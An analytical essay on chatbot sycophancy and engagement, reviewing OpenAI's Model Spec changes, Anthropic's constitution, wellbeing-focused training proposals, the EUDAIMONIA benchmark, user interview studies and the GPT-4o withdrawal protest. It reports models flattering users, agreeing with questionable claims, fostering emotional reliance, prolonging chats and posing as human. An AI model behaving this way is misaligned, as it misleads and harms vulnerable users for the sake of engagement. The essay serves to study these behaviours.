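In February 2025, OpenAI published a version of its Model Spec with a rule against sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company wanted ChatGPT to become less sycophantic. Under the rule, the facts in an answer should not depend on how someone phrases the question, and people who ask for a critique of their work should get one. An update that April still made ChatGPT flatter people, so a published rule is weak evidence of how a model will behave.

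OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set for up to three months ahead. Avoiding sycophancy is one of the assistant's defaults, some of which are easier to change than others. The assistant can adapt its tone to hints in a conversation, but it should give up truthfulness or objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. If the woman who quarrelled with her friend sounds upset, the assistant can answer gently, but it should not tell her she was right just because she is upset.

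In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI wrote that, for the product as a whole, it cares more about whether people leave "having done what you came for" than about time spent or clicks. Microsoft, by contrast, had counted longer conversations with XiaoIce as success. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions. If someone asked whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT was supposed to help her think the decision through without making it for her.

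In the same post, OpenAI said it was asking HCI researchers and clinicians to criticise its evaluation methods, and that HCI would be represented on a new advisory group. Design research therefore had a documented role in evaluating ChatGPT by 2025, though the post doesn't show how much effect the researchers' advice had.

OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return out of habit or loneliness. The measure is the same as retention in Google's HEART framework. According to the New York Times's sources, return visits had helped the sycophantic version of GPT-4o win its A/B tests, so a company that stops measuring time spent but still measures return visits can choose a sycophantic model again.

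OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several later revisions of the Model Spec:

- September 2025: a section called "No other objectives", in which OpenAI commits itself to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".
- October 2025: guidance on users who show signs of delusion or mania, and a section on respecting people's ties to the real world. This section discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, and users cannot override it.
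- December 2025: principles for users under 18.
- August 2026: more guidance on relationships with teenagers, and on how to respond when a user's premise is false or unsupported.

The word "non-beneficial" lets OpenAI decide which hours of use are good for people. The release notes also show that the company still acts on what users like. In January 2026 it cut one model's thinking time because it had found that users preferred faster responses. In March it reduced phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in another model's replies. Such phrases encourage people to keep talking, and users were seeing them seven months after OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to hold their attention.

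Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills probably does not want Claude to do all the work. Claude can also give emotional support while showing that it cares whether the person has other people to turn to.

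This standard resembles Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, because it depends on what kind of reliance people want to have. It is more demanding than a ban on flattery and harder to apply, because Claude often has to guess from a single conversation what someone would endorse.

### Three proposals to replace preference

Companies have mostly added these rules to a training process that still uses preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preference is the wrong target. They point out that a preference leaves out the values and reasons behind it, and that people's values may not fit on a single scale. They propose that an assistant follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. An evaluator would judge the assistant by those norms, as a medical board judges a doctor by professional standards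 rather than patient satisfaction.

The main difficulty is that a general assistant has no settled role. A friend, a therapist and a mediator could each behave well and still give the woman different advice about her quarrel. Somebody has to choose which of their norms the assistant follows, and at present the company usually does.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) considers four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. It defines an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, so an evaluator would look at who gains and who loses. If flattery brings the woman back to the product but leads her to lose a friend, it favours the developer over her, and perhaps her over the friend. These gains and losses have no common unit, so the evaluator must judge what counts as disproportionate. A preference score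 avoids this problem only because it leaves out everyone except the person who gives it.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a narrower proposal in *Position*. They would keep preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising, but want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. Users would also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

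To measure success, Anderson and colleagues would ask consenting users days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. They would also use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The answers arrive long after the conversation, so a developer who wants to train on them has to work out which replies helped. One option is to train a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. In its simplest form, the reward is then

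reward for a turn = predicted outcome after the turn - predicted outcome before it

Suppose the model first predicts that the woman will rate the friendship 5 out of 10 in a month. The assistant asks how her friend would describe the quarrel, and the prediction rises to 6. That turn earns 1 point, even if the question annoyed her. A month later she rates the friendship 7, which replaces the last prediction and adds another point. The total is 7 - 5 = 2. The predictions in between help the assistant learn which turns mattered, but they cancel out of the total, so they don't change which conversation scores best. As Anderson and colleagues recognise, the method can't establish whether the developer chose the right outcome to measure.

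Measurement is the proposal's weakest point. Many people won't answer a follow-up, and a friendship can recover for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The company would also have to keep records of private quarrels. Anderson and colleagues accept that the data would be noisy and sensitive, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking. Their reply is a good reason to try follow-ups in research, but it doesn't make the answers accurate enough for training.

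Making the mode optional answers much of the objection that it is paternalistic, but the people who most need to hear disagreement might not turn it on. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, just over half of the people who tried three chatbots preferred the sycophantic one, though the rest are a large potential audience for a coach.

### EUDAIMONIA

Testing an assistant's replies is easier than following its users for a month. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models against a code they had written with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. The code's three principles are that a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect relationships between people, and avoid prolonging a conversation beyond what the user came for.

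The researchers tested nine requirements under these principles. The requirements prohibit, for example, unsolicited compliments, agreement with questionable claims, pretended feelings and offers to replace human company. An informed adult can override the defaults, for instance by asking for role-play.

The test works as follows:

1. Find real messages. The researchers searched 1.4 million English prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. AI judges picked out casual opening messages to which ChatGPT's reply had broken a requirement. After removing duplicates and unsuitable messages, the researchers had 322.
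2. Add rewritten ones. AI models rewrote messages that had nearly qualified, making a violation more likely while keeping the topic and tone. This added 647 messages.
3. Choose the checks. Three older models, including GPT-4o, answered the messages. If any of them broke a requirement, it became a check for that message. This gave 3,147 checks.
4. Score the models. Each model replies to each message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges the reply. The violation rate is the share of checks that the model fails.

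In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 presents itself as the only person who understands the user's work, while Grok-4.7 replies that it does not experience things as a person would.

| Model | Checks failed |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |

xAI, which makes Grok, went from the highest rate to the lowest in 19 months. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%. Across all 26 models, the most common failures were not disclosing that they were AI when a user treated them as a person (63% of the relevant checks) and offering to replace human relationships (also 63%). Flattery came next, at 54%.

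More capable models did not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra both beat Grok-4.7 on a general capability index but broke more requirements. Extended thinking did not help Claude Opus 4.6 either, which failed 30.8% of checks without it and between 30.9% and 31.6% with it. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers need to train for these behaviours directly. That seems reasonable, though they varied thinking time in only one model.

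The researchers had published the opening messages in May 2026, and a company could have trained later models on them, so they kept 229 longer conversations private. On these, Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra again had the lowest failure rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%, which suggests that they had not just memorised the public test. The rates are higher than on the opening messages partly because a model fails a check if any one of its replies breaks the requirement.

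These rates do not measure how often assistants misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only situations in which at least one older model had failed. The comparison with GPT-4o is also slightly unfair, because its failures helped determine which checks were kept. More importantly, the researchers counted behaviours that earlier research links to risk, but did not measure whether those behaviours harmed anyone. For example, one requirement forbids a chatbot to say "we" as though it were human, but saying it may do little harm. A model could also pass by being cold and unhelpful, and a lonely person needs more from an assistant than the absence of violations.

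### People who use chatbots for support

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study in which 18 adults in the United States described how they used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. All 18 gave an initial interview, and smaller groups kept a diary for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a final interview.

Most participants had started with practical tasks such as schoolwork or drafting emails, and gradually moved on to personal matters. One could not afford therapy at $200, or even at a reduced rate. Another worried that friends would tire of hearing complaints. Participants valued a listener that was cheap and always available and did not seem to judge them.

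Many participants also noticed that the chatbot agreed too readily. They called this "glazing" and wrote instructions telling it to stop. One wished it would "fight with me a little bit more". Ending a conversation could also be difficult. One participant told the chatbot to ask no more questions, and it replied again to promise that it wouldn't. Another said the chatbot's questions had made a spiral of worry worse, and that talking to a human therapist had resolved it.

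Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies have designed these products for engagement. Their interviews show convincingly that the products can feel that way to users, but participants couldn't see what the companies trained their models to do. The interviews also covered only eighteen people, all of whom already relied on chatbots, so they can't show how common these problems are.

The study is more useful for interpreting continued use. Participants often knew about the flattery and the risk of dependence, but kept using the chatbot because they had no alternative that was available and affordable. Their return visits would look like approval in OpenAI's statistics. A designer concerned with their welfare would have to compare the chatbot with the other help they could get, and there might be none at two in the morning.

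### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI's stated aims faced a public test three days after it published them. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some said that they had lost a friend or a trusted source of support, and that the new model felt cold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers.

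The users were asking for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had just criticised. In its post of 4 August, the company admitted that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside the company, describes OpenAI's goal as a default personality that is warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds".

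On one reading, the protest was about autonomy. Adults had found something that helped them, and OpenAI took it away without asking. They knew their own circumstances better than the company did, and some had compared the two models before choosing one. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, someone who claimed to work in mental health defended GPT-4o for recognising the courage it takes to seek help. Other people's delusions seem a poor reason to deny such users a model that suits them, just as a bar does not refuse everyone a drink because some customers are alcoholics.

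On the welfare reading, the strength of the protest was a warning, because a product that encourages attachment will produce customers who plead to keep it, whether or not it is good for them. People whom GPT-4o had harmed were also less likely to campaign for its return, particularly if they had stopped using it. Another user in the Reddit study complained that GPT-4o had persuaded people they were "the next genius". The protest doesn't show which experience was more common. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, while about 9.5% raised serious concerns, but they did so by counting words from lists, a rough way to judge opinion.

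But concern for welfare does not necessarily favour removing a harmful attachment suddenly, because the removal can cause distress too. One man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT. He knew that she wasn't real, but said that OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had "lobotomized" her. When he tried to recreate her on another platform, he got "a xerox of a Xerox". A designer who took his welfare seriously would have planned for the distress that the changes could cause.

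Respect for autonomy doesn't oblige a company to keep every model running forever either. Both readings support advance notice and help with the change. They differ over whether OpenAI should have kept offering GPT-4o to people who understood the risks. Neither reading justifies restoring it only for subscribers, because paying a monthly fee doesn't make people less vulnerable or give them a stronger claim to decide for themselves. The cost of running an extra model may better explain the restriction.

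OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. In the months before that, it could have learned more by following people who kept the old model and people who moved to GPT-5, ideally after randomly assigning willing users to one or the other. Measures of their sleep, friendships and distress would have been better evidence than the protest for choosing between the two readings.

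Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold, though these were not necessarily the same users. They blame the single default personality, which has to suit both people who want a coach and people who want comfort. OpenAI has kept adjusting its default, making one model more conversational in January 2026 and then "more measured and grounded in tone" in February. Users can also adjust ChatGPT's warmth in its settings, which gives them some choice without OpenAI keeping an old model available.

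### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a model can test whether its replies follow the company's published rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026) released 596 prompts for this purpose, covering 225 points in OpenAI's Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

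Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they do not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The suite averages fewer than three prompts per rule, so it can show little about any single rule, including the one on sycophancy. OpenAI tests sycophancy separately. An OpenAI model also grades the replies, though people checked the grading guides against replies they had labelled themselves.

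*SpecEval* (2025), a broader test built by outsiders, uses 2,360 prompts to check 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In its main analysis, each company's own model judges whether that company's models follow its rules. This reveals inconsistencies, but a model may not detect faults it shares with the model it is judging.

Other promises concern what happens inside the company or in people's lives, and a test of replies can't reach them.

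| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid sycophancy by default | Replies to test questions | How much weight training gives to users' approval |
| Do not optimise for revenue or non-beneficial time | Whether replies contain hooks that prolong a chat | Which measures decide whether a model launches |
| Encourage breaks | Whether the reminders appear | Whether people stop, and feel better for it |
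| Support real-world relationships | What the assistant tells a lonely user | Whether users see more or less of their friends |

Search Engine Journal reports that, according to figures OpenAI published, replies that fell short of the company's standards dropped by 65% to 80% after a change to ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own evaluations and reviews by clinicians. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't measure what happened to the people who received the replies.

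Anderson and colleagues want companies to state what each mode optimises for and to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update. Outsiders could then see whether a new model had become more flattering or more distant. Publishing session lengths would be of limited help, because a short session can mean either that the assistant solved the problem or that the user gave up.
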